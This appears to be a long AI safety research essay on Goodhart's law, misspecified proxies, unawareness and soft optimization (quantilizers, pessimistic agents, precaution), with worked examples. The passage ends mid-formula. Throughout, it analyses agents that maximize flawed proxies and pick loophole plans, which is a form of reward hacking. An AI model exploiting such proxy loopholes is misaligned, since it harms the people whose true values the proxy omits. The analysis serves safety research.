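An agent is calibrated if its estimates are right on average, so that the plans it expects to be worth 8 average 8. Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats at least the regressional form of Goodhart's law, but withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* because Bayesian updating does not guarantee calibration.

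An agent can become almost certain of a wrong answer when the right one is not among its hypotheses. Suppose an agent wants to know how often a certain kind of high-scoring plan succeeds. It considers only 30% and 60%, which it thinks equally likely, but the true rate is 50%. After 1,000 trials with 500 successes, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 10²⁹ to 1 in favour of 60%, because 60% fits the data better than 30% does. The agent is now practically certain of a figure that is 10 points too high, and more data of the same kind will only make it more certain. If a success is worth 10, a failure is worth −10, and a safe alternative is worth 1, the agent expects the gamble to be worth 2 and takes it every time, although its true expected value is 0. If the two hypotheses were 40% and 60%, the agent would never settle on either, because each success would shift its odds one way and each failure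 would shift them back by the same factor.

One Bayesian guarantee holds even without realizability. If a hypothesis starts with probability *p*, the agent's total logarithmic loss (a standard penalty for assigning low probability to what happens) never exceeds that hypothesis's total loss by more than log(1/*p*). So in the long run the agent predicts about as well as its best hypothesis. But if that hypothesis is off by 10 points, the guarantee does little to protect an agent that bets on it.

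A calibrated learner would notice the error, roughly by keeping a tally of how its estimates compare with outcomes. In Demski's example, it finds that plans with an estimated value above 0.99 are really worth 0.5 on average, marks them all down, and moves on to plans estimated at around 0.989. A Bayesian could add 50% to its list of hypotheses, but a rule that corrects the agent's own final estimates is harder to write as a hypothesis about the world, so calibrated learning may not be Bayesian. Calibration also doesn't solve the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because an agent can't learn from outcomes it has rarely or never met.

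Armstrong had proposed something similar in the 2019 post that Demski was replying to. A robot has to cross a room full of unfamiliar objects, some of which people value. It loses one point for every turn it takes and 10 points for every valued object it crushes. People first guess that one object in twelve is valued, then one in nine, and finally one in six, though in hindsight they would say one in three. At one in six, the robot's best route takes nine turns and crushes two objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3. But the robot can see that people keep underestimating, so it raises the figure to one in three itself and picks a route that puts only one object at risk.

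This works because the robot already has a variable for the thing people are getting wrong. In the comments, Wei Dai described a kind of computation that is in fact terrible, but that people had told the AI was worth exactly 0, with no uncertainty, and asked how the AI could work out that they were mistaken. Armstrong replied that this part of the proposal was more of an aspiration. Dai also worried that an AI left permanently unsure of V would waste vast resources on things people might value but don't. Armstrong thought the loss could be worth accepting if the likely alternative was maximizing the wrong function.

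### Features that nobody listed

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves its theorem about omitted features in a few lines. A state of the world *s* is a list of features, each with a minimum value. The state is feasible only if its cost *c*(*s*) is at most 0. Cost is continuous and rises with every feature, and U rises with every feature it includes.

Suppose the agent settles on a state that maximizes U, while some omitted feature *k* is still above its floor. Lower *k* by a small amount ε. U stays the same, because it doesn't depend on *k*, but the cost falls. Since cost is continuous, the saving will pay for a small increase δ in some feature *j* that U does include. Writing **e** for a step of one unit in a single feature, the new state is

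$$s' = s - \varepsilon\, \mathbf{e}_k + \delta\, \mathbf{e}_j$$

The new state is feasible and has a higher U, so the original state did not maximize U. Every omitted feature must therefore end at its floor.

The proof does not use V, so the theorem alone does not show that anything bad happens. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal." To prove harm, they add a condition called compactness. Ignoring the floors, it requires that, for any given level, the feasible states where V is at least that high form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. They prove that, under this condition, maximizing any such proxy eventually pushes V below any chosen level, provided that the floor of an omitted feature is low enough.

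That proviso matters a lot in Neth's example of happiness *x* and beauty *y*, where maximizing *x* alone brought V to about 4.25, with beauty at its floor of 0. With a floor of −5, V would end at about −0.7, and with a floor of −100, at about −96. Whether 4.25 counts as a disaster depends on where the world started. It is a clear loss from (3, 3), worth 6, but a small improvement from (2, 2), worth 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so Neth finds the condition too weak to explain why proxies fail. It is also too strong, because no utility function with a lower limit can satisfy it. Squeezing V into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states would violate compactness, yet the agent would do the same harm.

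Neth suggests two replacements:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that maximizes V, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its floor now, and every feasible state that puts it at its floor is worse than the present state.

Combined with the theorem, Minimal Balance implies that maximizing the proxy doesn't produce the best outcome, which in the example has about 3.32 of each feature. Actual Balance implies that maximizing the proxy leaves things worse than they are today. In the example, it holds if the current state is (3, 3) but fails if it is (2, 2). Both conditions depend only on how V ranks states, so they don't require a numerical scale for value.

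Actual Balance is plausible for a world that people have long adjusted to suit themselves, but it is an assumption about features that nobody is measuring. It implies Armstrong's earlier inequality, with the present state as the default policy, so a maximizer that knew it held would have a reason not to maximize the proxy. The agent still wouldn't learn how far to optimize the proxy. Actual Balance implies that a world with no beauty is bad, but it implies nothing about a world with 0.1 units of beauty, which is worth only about 4.34.

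### Neth's dilemma and chill optimization

Neth argues from these results that anyone applying decision theory faces a dilemma in choosing a utility function. One that reflects everything of value is too complicated to write down. A narrower one can be written down, but it is a proxy, and maximizing it will eventually do harm if the balance conditions hold.

One response is that decision theory requires only coherent preferences, not a formula. A well-known family of theorems shows that an agent with coherent preferences acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Neth replies that the theorems leave open which utility function this is, so an AI system could obey every axiom and still kill everyone. This also limits the case against mild optimization, because showing that a maximizer is coherent does not show that it does well according to V.

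Another option is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can reach the best state if each new proxy covers the features that currently matter most and least, and nothing else changes in the meantime. But this requires people to measure how much every feature contributes to V, and being able to do that would largely remove the need for a proxy.

Chill optimization requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. Starting from (3, 3), an agent can use up spare resources and raise *x* to about 3.58, which brings V to 6.58. Raising *x* further reduces *y*, and V starts to fall. An agent that stops there has gained something without knowing what the proxy left out. If it notices the decline only when *y* has dropped to 2, V is back at 6, and if it notices when *y* is down to 1, V has fallen to 5.17. Neth mentions delays of this kind, but the main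 worry is that people may be unable to tell which way V is moving, because it can depend on things they can't measure. When V does fall, the agent may not be the cause. A maximizer that received the same warning would stop too, so the rule adds the ability to act on a warning without having a hypothesis to explain it.

### How much an objective would have to contain

Armstrong hoped to solve the problem of missing hypotheses by making the set of candidates large enough and using people's behaviour to pick out the right one. A theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) suggests how much information this could take. The paper considers an agent that understands its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed proxy defined over outcomes. The baseline is the best policy an agent could choose while knowing nothing about V or the environment.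 An untrained robot, for instance, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless, whereas a highly capable robot with an arbitrary goal is much more dangerous.

In their simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability *s* and attainable with probability *a*, independently of all the others. For the agent's chosen outcome to be safe with probability at least *t*, where *t* is larger than *s*, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about V:

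$$\frac{1}{a}\left[\, t \log_2 \frac{t}{s} + (1-t) \log_2 \frac{1-t}{1-s} \,\right]$$

The expression in brackets reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/*a* appears because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the agent needs a long list of alternatives. If 1% of outcomes are safe, one in a million is attainable, and the agent should have an even chance of reaching a safe outcome, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. That is not much, but Marklund and colleagues expect realistic cases to require far more. For a coding agent, an outcome is the whole record of what it will observe. Specifying one might take terabytes, and the agent could need millions or billions of alternatives.

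Those estimates depend heavily on assuming independence. In the basic theorem, learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about another that is almost identical. An extension allows perfect generalization within known groups of outcomes, but none between groups. Human values surely have more structure than that, so the true requirement could be much smaller.

The theorem also concerns an agent that treats its proxy as final, even if that proxy is a fixed Bayesian mixture. But an agent with the right joint prior over V and the environment would do at least as well on average as the baseline, because it could always choose the baseline policy. Ordinary, uninformed behaviour tends to turn out acceptably, and this agent would treat that as evidence about V. A critic of softness can therefore accept the theorem and argue that the catastrophe happens because the agent ignores evidence.

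Marklund and colleagues also prove a result in favour of restraint, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy within that limit, combined with some strength of KL penalty, lets the agent do better than the baseline. The result requires that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The theorem does not provide a way to find the right strength. Its reference distribution is spread over the best uninformed policies, so it gives the agent the information the proxy lacks about which kinds of behaviour are usually harmless.

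### Small errors in the prior

A prior can also be slightly wrong about the shape of the error distribution. The *AISC team report*, written by participants in the 2023 AI Safety Camp, examined how an option's expected V depends on its score when very large errors are rarer (thinner tails) or more common (heavier tails).

Suppose, for example, that the true value V and the error each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that V is normally distributed. If the errors are also normal, an option that scores 6 has an expected V of 3. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the same option has an expected V of only about 1.4, and a higher score would barely raise it. An agent that wrongly assumes normal errors will expect 3 and choose this option over a sure 2. With Laplace errors, only about 1 option in 3,600 scores 6 or more, but a search through many thousands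 of options will find some.

Better modelling can fix this, but only if the agent's hypotheses include the Laplace distribution. An agent that began with even odds on the two distributions would, after seeing a score of 6, become about 92% confident in the Laplace one, lower its estimate to about 1.5, and take the guaranteed 2.

The AISC team simulated a similar problem with two kinds of action. The scores of safe actions tracked V closely, while those of unsafe actions hardly did. An agent with the correct distribution could identify and avoid the unsafe actions, but the Goodhart effect returned when the agent used an estimated distribution. The team called this a second-level Goodhart's law, because the agent is then maximizing a proxy for expected V. One could add a prior over the ways in which the first prior might be wrong, but that prior could be wrong too. The team suspected that further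 levels would not help, because if a second level captured the agent's knowledge better, the agent must have done a poor job on the first. A commenter was more hopeful about conservative priors, ideally with provable limits on the damage from a mistake.

### Softness or a better model

These difficulties led the AISC team to consider soft optimization, but the team left testing it to future work. Demski argued only that the case for maximizing expected utility is unclear, not that maximizing it is wrong. Demski liked that quantilizers allow more optimization the more one trusts the proxy. In the thousand-plan example, where the average error under the reference distribution was 0.11 points, someone willing to accept an average error of 1.1 points can set *q* to 0.1. If the proxy were ten times as accurate, the same tolerance would allow *q* = 0.01.

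Soft rules can also rest on false assumptions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 plans were loopholes, each scoring 10. The top tenth would then be all loopholes, so the quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would always choose one, for a V of −100. The bound would still hold, but it would be useless, because the average error under the reference distribution would now be 11 points and the bound is ten times that, or 110.

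Still, the quantilizer needs a different kind of knowledge from the Bayesian. Its guarantee depends only on the average error being small under the reference distribution, which can be true even if V is not among anyone's hypotheses. People might have good reason to believe this about ordinary human behaviour, because such behaviour has seldom been catastrophic. To build the same fact into a mixture, as Armstrong recommended, a Bayesian would first have to assign probabilities to the huge number of error functions compatible with it.

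## Possibilities nobody has thought of

A Bayesian can assign those probabilities only after listing the ways U might go wrong, and nobody may have thought of some of them. Early industrialists did not weigh global warming against the benefits of burning coal, because the idea was beyond the science of their time. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) use this example in *Beyond Uncertainty* to introduce unawareness, which they also call limited awareness. They count an agent as aware of a possibility only if it could consider that possibility in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. So people can be unaware of something because they lack the concepts for it or because it has slipped their minds.

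Unawareness differs from low probability and from ambiguity, where the agent has no single probability distribution. In the thousand-plan example, an agent that sees a 1% chance of a loophole in the plan that scores 10 thinks a loophole is improbable. An agent that can only put the chance between 1% and 30% faces ambiguity. An agent that has never thought of loopholes is unaware of them. It chooses as if their probability were zero, but it has never judged them impossible.

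An agent that overlooks some possibilities without suspecting it has no reason of its own to hold back. An agent that suspects its list of possibilities is incomplete is harder to describe formally. Grant and Quiggin show in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* that, on the standard logical treatment of belief and awareness, nobody can believe that there are propositions of which they are unaware. They argue that past experience can still support this belief, since someone who has repeatedly discovered that they had overlooked something important has good grounds for thinking it will happen again.

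### A hypothesis called "something else"

The obvious way to represent this suspicion is to add one more hypothesis, "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all, to the agent's list. The agent can then treat any discovery as filling in part of a hypothesis it already had, and keep using ordinary probabilities.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of a catch-all covering every possibility it has missed. To understand "everything else", the agent would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, which by assumption it lacks. They prefer a more modest catch-all that stands for whatever the agent thinks it may have left out, and they use one to model agents that expect to become aware of more possibilities.

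Even the modest version leaves a gap in the calculation of expected utility. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 2% chance that something it hasn't thought of will determine what the top plan is worth. Otherwise, the plan is worth 10. If *u* is the average value of the plan in the unknown cases, its expected true utility is

$$0.98 \times 10 + 0.02\,u = 9.8 + 0.02\,u$$

The agent should choose this plan over the safer one, which is worth 8, if *u* is above −90, and the safer one if *u* is below that. But the agent can't work out *u*, because "something else" doesn't describe any particular outcome.

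The agent has the same problem when it learns from evidence. Suppose it tries the plan on a small scale and gets a result that had a 10% probability under its other hypotheses. If the result had a 90% probability under the catch-all, Bayes' rule would raise the catch-all from 2% to about 16%. If it had a 0.1% probability, the catch-all would fall to about 0.02%. The agent has no basis for either the 90% or the 0.1%, because a hypothesis without content makes no predictions.

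Karni and Vierø (2016) set out axioms under which an agent's choices reveal the probability it assigns to discovering unknown consequences, and the utility it assigns to consequences that nobody can imagine and that may not exist. Expected utility is then well defined. However, these probabilities and utilities describe the agent's existing attitude to the unknown, so the agent cannot use them to decide whether to be bold or timid.

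### Revising beliefs after a discovery

When an agent does discover something it had overlooked, ordinary Bayesian updating cannot accommodate it, because updating only moves probability among hypotheses already on the list. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for this situation. The new possibilities take probability from the old ones in proportion, so the ratios between the old probabilities stay the same. If P is the agent's distribution before the discovery and P⁺ its distribution afterwards, then for any two old possibilities A and B,

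$$\frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The name fits because ordinary updating does the opposite, removing possibilities and scaling up the survivors.

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) illustrates the rule with tomorrow's weather. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 that it will be rainy and cold and 0.1 that it will be snowy and cold. They then realize that it might instead be misty. If they give mist a credence of 0.2, the other two fall to 0.32 and 0.08, which keeps their ratio at 4 to 1. If they had realized only that any kind of weather could be humid or dry, they would split each old possibility in two without having to change its total credence.

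The rule does not determine how much probability a new possibility should get. Suppose an agent thinks its top plan is 99% likely to be worth 10 and 1% likely to be a loophole worth −100, so the plan's expected value is 8.9. An alternative plan is worth 8. The agent then thinks of a side effect that would make the top plan worth −50, and it keeps the old ratio of 99 to 1 between the original outcomes. If it gives the side effect a probability of 1%, the top plan's expected value falls to about 8.3, which still beats the alternative. If it gives the side effect 2%, the expected value falls to about 7.7 and the agent should switch.

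Mahtani also argues that keeping the ratios can be a mistake. In one example, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear singing from the shower. You think Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, you also have a credence of 0.5 that the singer is a tenant. Then you realize there may be another tenant. The rule requires "Bob" and "a tenant" to stay equally probable, which leaves no probability that the other tenant is singing. It seems more natural to lower "Bob" and "the landlord" equally, perhaps to 0.4 each, and give the other tenant 0.2.

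But the same repair fails for a coin toss. You are about to see the toss of a fair ten pence coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. Then you become aware that a few of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If you lower "heads" and "lion" to 0.4 each and give Stonehenge 0.2, you give a fair coin a 60% chance of landing tails. The two cases have the same formal structure, so a rule based only on that structure cannot give the right answer in both. Mahtani concludes that the right revision depends on attitudes the agent was already disposed to have towards possibilities it had not yet considered.

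Steele and Stefánsson also reject reverse Bayesianism as a general requirement, because a discovery can itself be evidence about the old possibilities. For example, an agent that first learns of a trick for inflating proxy scores should become more suspicious of the top plan, which changes the old ratio between the probabilities of "sound" and "loophole". They defend a restricted version that keeps a ratio only when the new possibilities have no bearing on it. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani's cases by dividing the process into two stages, in which the agent first revises its set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to the new set. Roussos argues that nobody can properly state a rule for the second stage without a theory of the first.

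Whichever account is right, all these rules apply only after an agent has discovered a new possibility. An agent that has to decide now, knowing only that it may have missed something, needs a different kind of guidance.

### Precaution from past surprises

Grant and Quiggin's *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012) models a decision maker who is considering a project that may carry a hazard they have never thought of. As an illustration, suppose the project brings a benefit of 10. In 60% of cases the only hazard is minor, with a 50% chance of doing 4 points of damage. In the other 40% there is a major hazard, with a 50% chance of doing 100 points of damage. A study costs 1 and shows which kind of case it is. The decision maker knows only about the minor hazard.

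| Policy | Value on the decision maker's model | Value on the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 8 | −11.2 |
| Study, then approve unless there is a major hazard | 7 | 3.8 |
| Reject without a study | 0 | 0 |

A decision maker who maximizes expected utility approves the project without a study. The study looks like a waste of 1 point, because their model contains nothing important for it to reveal.

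Grant and Quiggin compare this with two precautionary rules. The strong rule excludes any option open to bad surprises, as long as there is an option that isn't. It rejects the project and even the study, since the study might end in a loss of 1. The modified rule allows a risky option if the decision maker can add a fallback that caps the loss, so it permits the study. Grant and Quiggin prove that the strong rule beats naive maximization exactly when the naive choice has a negative value on the full model. When that value is negative and a suitable fallback exists, the modified rule beats the strong one if a bad surprise is less likely than not.

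Requiring a secure option answers Cass Sunstein's objection that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing, because every course of action carries some risk. This requirement is also hard to meet. In soft optimization, the reference distribution plays a similar role, and it is secure only if ordinary behaviour remains as safe as it has been.

Grant and Quiggin accept that a precautionary rule can never raise expected utility on the decision maker's own model. The case for the rule is inductive and rests on evidence from outside the model, namely that similar decisions have gone badly because of things people hadn't considered.

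A critic of softness can put that experience to a different use. Suppose that 40% of similar projects turned out to have a major hazard, and that those projects were worth −40 on average. The decision maker can now give "something else" a probability and a utility:

$$0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times (-40) = -11.2$$

Even without a precautionary rule, a maximizer with these figures would not approve the project without a study. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists redundancy as a standard objection to such principles, and with records this good the objection succeeds. Grant and Quiggin answer that inductive reasoning about surprises doesn't usually yield well-defined probabilities. That may well be right, but it also limits how far the decision maker can use their theorems, because whether the strong rule beats maximizing depends on the full model, which by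 assumption the decision maker does not have.

Precaution may still help a regulator get better information. Grant and Quiggin consider a developer who receives the 10 points of benefit and bears none of the damage. If the regulator approves projects by default, the developer has no reason to pay for a study that might lead to a rejection. Rejecting any project submitted without a study may make the study worth its cost to the developer.

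### Whether high scores attract surprises

The inductive argument depends on surprises being mostly bad, but Grant and Quiggin say that surprises can be good or bad. Karni and Vierø mention both the discovery of a new continent and the arrival of syphilis in Europe as consequences that Columbus could not have listed before setting sail. If unknown effects are good as often as they are bad, and equally large, they cancel out like Armstrong's mirror-image errors and give the agent no reason for restraint.

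A defender of restraint can reply that an agent searching for the highest proxy score does not meet a fair sample of surprises. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 involves some factor that nobody has thought of, and that this factor makes proxy scores erratic. Among plans without it, 1 in 100,000 scores 10 or more. Among plans with it, 1 in 10 does. The share of plans scoring 10 or more that involve the factor is then

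$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.1}{0.001 \times 0.1 + 0.999 \times 0.00001} \approx 91\%$$

although only 0.1% of all plans involve it. Searching for high scores has made the unknown factor about 900 times as common.

The score overstates what a high-scoring plan is worth even if the factor's good and bad effects on V cancel out. Suppose a plan involving the factor is worth the same on average as a typical plan, say 4.3. A plan that scores 10 is then worth about 0.09 × 10 + 0.91 × 4.3, or 4.8, so the agent would do much better with a plan reliably worth 8.

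This reply needs three assumptions. First, the unknown factor must influence the proxy U, because a side effect unconnected to U will be no more common among the top plans than anywhere else. (The connection can be indirect, such as the competition for resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.) Second, the factor must raise scores without raising V to match. A plan may score 10 because it uses a real opportunity that nobody had imagined, and an agent that distrusts all such plans will reject its best discoveries. With the numbers above, the agent should take the top plan if plans involving the factor are worth more than about 7.8 on average. Third, the factor must be rarer among plans with lower scores, or the agent will gain nothing by retreating to them.

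A maximizer that knew these figures would avoid the top plans without any soft rule. If nobody has conceived of the factor, the best substitute for the figures is a record of how earlier high-scoring plans turned out, but a more powerful search will soon find plans that score higher than any in that record. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would keep the factor's share to at most 1% instead of 91%, whether or not anyone has thought of it. But somebody still has to judge that 1% is an acceptable risk without knowing what the factor does.

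### Pessimism about the unprecedented

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to protect against failures that designers cannot describe. Their agent is an idealized reinforcement learner, which means that it tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. It has a mentor, such as a person, who can choose actions on its behalf. At each step, the agent does the following:

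1. It updates its probabilities for a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far.
2. It takes the most probable models, one after another, until together they have more than a fraction β of the total probability.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward among those models is highest. This is the maxmin rule applied to the more probable models.
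4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do. If this beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

The main safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened. Let *w* be the prior probability of the true world-model. Now imagine a second model that is identical to the true one until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Let *c* be the prior probability of this doom model divided by *w*. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least

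$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

the agent will never be the one to make E happen for the first time.

The two models make the same predictions until E happens, so until then the doom model stays *c* times as probable as the true one. If β is high enough, the agent always considers the doom model. Any policy that would cause E immediately then has a worst case of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The rest of the proof shows that the true model's probability is unlikely ever to fall far enough for the agent to stop considering the doom model.

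The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose the true model has a prior probability of 1% and the doom model is a thousand times less probable. A 99% guarantee then requires a β of 0.9999999. If the agent first watches the mentor until it gives the true model a probability of 90%, β can fall to about 0.99999. A β of 0.95 would provide no guarantee in either case.

The agent is still useful despite its pessimism. In the long run, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would and asks for help less and less often. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, heads brings a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however high β is.

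The theorem can cover possibilities that the designers haven't thought of, as long as the agent's models include them. The designers don't have to describe E, or even imagine it, but the agent's set of models has to contain both the true model and the doom model for E. Cohen and Hutter suggest a set as large as all computable world-models. This would make the assumption harmless for an agent with unlimited computing power, which would be aware of practically everything. A real agent would have to work with a much smaller set, and if the true model is not in it, the theorem does not apply.

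The designers' own unawareness is also a problem, because the value of β that guards against an event depends on *c*, which depends on the event. A very high β protects against every event whose doom model is probable enough, but the designers cannot check whether a disaster they have never imagined meets that condition.

The caution comes from the maxmin rule, not the agent's uncertainty. Suppose the true model and the doom model were the only two, and the doom model were a thousand times less probable. An expected utility maximizer would then cause E for an improvement in reward of just over 0.1%. The proof works for any event, so the pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented good events as well as bad ones, unless the mentor causes them.

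### Suspending judgment and keeping options open

Another response to unawareness is to stop looking for precise expected values. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni considers people who want to do the most good for everyone, now and in the future. They can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, and DiGiovanni doubts that their intuitions account for the missing ones precisely enough. DiGiovanni proposes evaluating strategies by an "unawareness-inclusive expected value" but argues that these values are too imprecise to compare. *Cluelessness* (2026) restates the argument and invites objections to it. *The Train to Arbitraryland* quotes the conclusion that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other based on their overall consequences.

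If that is correct, it undermines the case against softness, because that case requires an agent to rank its options by expected V. But it doesn't favour softness either. Suppose that, on the agent's evidence, the top plan could be worth anything from −30 to 30 and a more ordinary plan anything from 5 to 9. Some reasonable estimates favour the top plan and others the ordinary one. A quantilizer that usually picks an ordinary plan and occasionally picks the top one is no easier to rank. An agent with imprecise beliefs would therefore be permitted either to hold back or to maximize the proxy, unless it adds a rule, such as maxmin, for choosing among options it can't compare.

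The conclusion also depends on how many possibilities the agent is missing. A character in *The Train to Arbitraryland* complains that DiGiovanni never specifies who "we" are. An action's total effect on the future is extremely hard to foresee, but Grant and Quiggin think the list of possibilities may be practically complete for a decision people have made many times. An agent painting a car has much less reason to suspend judgment than one redesigning an economy.

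Keeping options open is easier to defend, because it can pay off even if surprises are as likely to be good as bad. Suppose a plan is worth 8 as far as the agent knows, but there is some probability *x* of a surprise that adds or subtracts 100 with equal chances. If the agent commits itself to the plan, it gets 8 on average whatever *x* is. If it pays 1 for a trial that would reveal the surprise in time, it can carry on after good news and stop after bad news, for a payoff of 107 or −1. The trial is worth

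$$7(1-x) + 53x = 7 + 46x$$

on average, which is more than 8 once *x* exceeds about 2.2%. The agent needs only a rough idea of how common and how large surprises are, and doesn't have to guess which way they will go.

A maximizer counts the value of learning only about possibilities in its model. This limits Shah's earlier reply that a maximizer already counts the value of information. Grant and Quiggin discuss an earlier defence of precaution based on the value of information. In their example, a decision maker who had never thought of a major hazard assigned no value to the study that would have revealed it. Someone who knows they may have missed possibilities has a reason to value flexibility more highly than their model implies.

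An agent can be flexible without optimizing mildly, by running a trial of its highest-scoring plan and then pursuing that plan as hard as it can. The trial also has to reveal any problem while there is still time to stop. Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who can fight an invasive cactus by releasing a moth that eats it or by uprooting the plants by hand. The conservationist can stop uprooting on any day but can't call back the moths if they start eating native plants. (Australia released such a moth in the 1920s and it eradicated the cactus, but some of the country's other imported pest controls ended badly.) When the agent can't rely on changing course later, as with the moth, unawareness gives it a reason to choose a lower-scoring plan only if it also has grounds to think that bad surprises are more common than good ones or are concentrated among the highest-scoring plans.

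## Soft choice as the best answer to a worst case

A quantilizer limits how often an agent runs into bad surprises, even if nobody can say what they are. No other rule does better for an agent that plans for the worst and has one particular belief about the proxy's errors. KL-regularized choice is optimal under a different belief. These results are an answer to the critics on their own terms, because the softness follows from what the agent believes, though the beliefs are rather odd.

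### Taylor's bound

Suppose that each option *a* has a hidden cost *c*(*a*), which is never negative and which the proxy leaves out. In the example with which MIRI announced Taylor's work, a system told to win money on the stock market ignores the risk of causing a crash. A quantilizer never gives an option more than *p*(*a*)/*q*, so its expected cost satisfies

$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\, c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a p(a)\, c(a)$$

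That is the whole proof. It works for every cost function, so nobody has to know which options are costly.

The quantilizer also has the highest average proxy score of any rule with this guarantee. Suppose a rule π meets the guarantee for every possible cost function. One such function assigns a cost of 1/*p*(*b*) to a single option *b* and zero to every other option. Its expected cost is 1 under the reference distribution and π(*b*)/*p*(*b*) under the rule, so π(*b*) can be at most *p*(*b*)/*q*. Since *b* could be any option, every option has such a cap. Within these caps, a rule gets the highest average proxy score by giving the best options as much probability as allowed, in order, until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

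The bound covers one decision. An agent that quantilizes ten decisions separately with *q* = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of choices 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the reference distribution. If the total cost is just the sum of the costs of the separate decisions, it is still at most ten times the reference cost. But a trader's orders could each be harmless and together crash the market. To keep the factor at ten, the agent has to quantilize over whole sequences of orders.

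### Knowing only the average error

Taylor's bound leaves *q* open. To derive it, suppose the agent knows just one thing about how V relates to U, namely that they differ by at most *e* on average under the reference distribution:

$$\sum_a p(a)\, |U(a) - V(a)| \le e$$

Many functions satisfy this condition, and the agent doesn't assign probabilities to them. It judges each way of choosing by the lowest average V that any of these functions would give it. A set of utility functions used this way is called an infrafunction.

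An infrafunction can make a lottery strictly better than every option in it. Suppose one candidate for V rates two plans 10 and 0, and another rates them 0 and 10. Either plan alone has a worst case of 0, but a fair coin toss between them is worth 5 under both candidates. An ordinary utility function can never give this result, because the value of a lottery is then an average of the values of its parts. (A further theorem concerns whether such an agent would keep its infrafunction as it learns, which is a matter for later.)

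For the average-error belief, the worst case has a simple formula. Let *M* be the largest ratio π(*a*)/*p*(*a*) for any option. Then

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,[U(a) - V(a)] \;\le\; M \sum_a p(a)\,|U(a) - V(a)| \;\le\; M e$$

The loss can actually reach *Me*. This happens if V equals U everywhere except at the option with the largest ratio, where U is too high by *e*/*p*(*a*). The worst-case value of a rule is therefore

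$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - e \cdot \max_a \frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}$$

For any given *M*, the quantilizer with *q* = 1/*M* is the rule with the highest average U, by the argument about caps. So some quantilizer always has the best worst case, if we count proxy maximization and copying the reference distribution as the two extremes of quantilization.

In the thousand-plan example, raising *M* from 1 towards 10 moves probability from the plans that score 4 to the top tenth, and each unit of *M* adds 0.402 to the average score. Beyond 10, the only way to gain is to move probability from the plans that score 8 to the one that scores 10, which adds just 0.002 per unit. Each unit also costs *e* in the worst case. That gives three ranges:

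| Average error *e* | Best rule | Guaranteed average V |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.002 | Maximize the proxy | 10 − 1,000*e* |
| 0.002 to 0.402 | Quantilize with *q* = 0.1 | 8.02 − 10*e* |
| Above 0.402 | Copy the reference distribution | 4.402 − *e* |

This partly answers Armstrong's complaint that nobody has a principled way to set *q*. Here *q* follows from the scores and *e*, and an agent that misjudges *e* by a factor of ten may still choose the right *q*. The range is so wide because the scores come in steps. If they were spread smoothly, the best *q* would shift as *e* changed. The real average error in the example is 0.11, so the guarantee at *q* = 0.1 is 6.92. The quantilizer gets exactly that, because the loophole is already in one of the worst places it could be.

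Stopping short of the maximum score without randomizing does badly by this standard. An agent that settles on one plan with a score of 8 has *M* = 1,000, and its worst case is 8 − 110 = −102, which is lower than the proxy maximizer's −100. The plan is actually worth 8, but the agent's belief doesn't rule out that it is the loophole.

### Other ways of being wrong

The average-error belief is one of a family. Pick a number *k* of at least 1, and suppose the agent knows that

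$$\Big(\sum_a p(a)\,|U(a) - V(a)|^k\Big)^{1/k} \le e$$

Mathematicians call the left side an Lᵖ norm, with *p* for the number written *k* here. The larger *k* is, the more a few big errors count towards the limit. When *k* is finite, the rule with the best worst case has the form

$$\pi(a) \propto p(a)\, \max(U(a) - b,\, 0)^{\,k-1}$$

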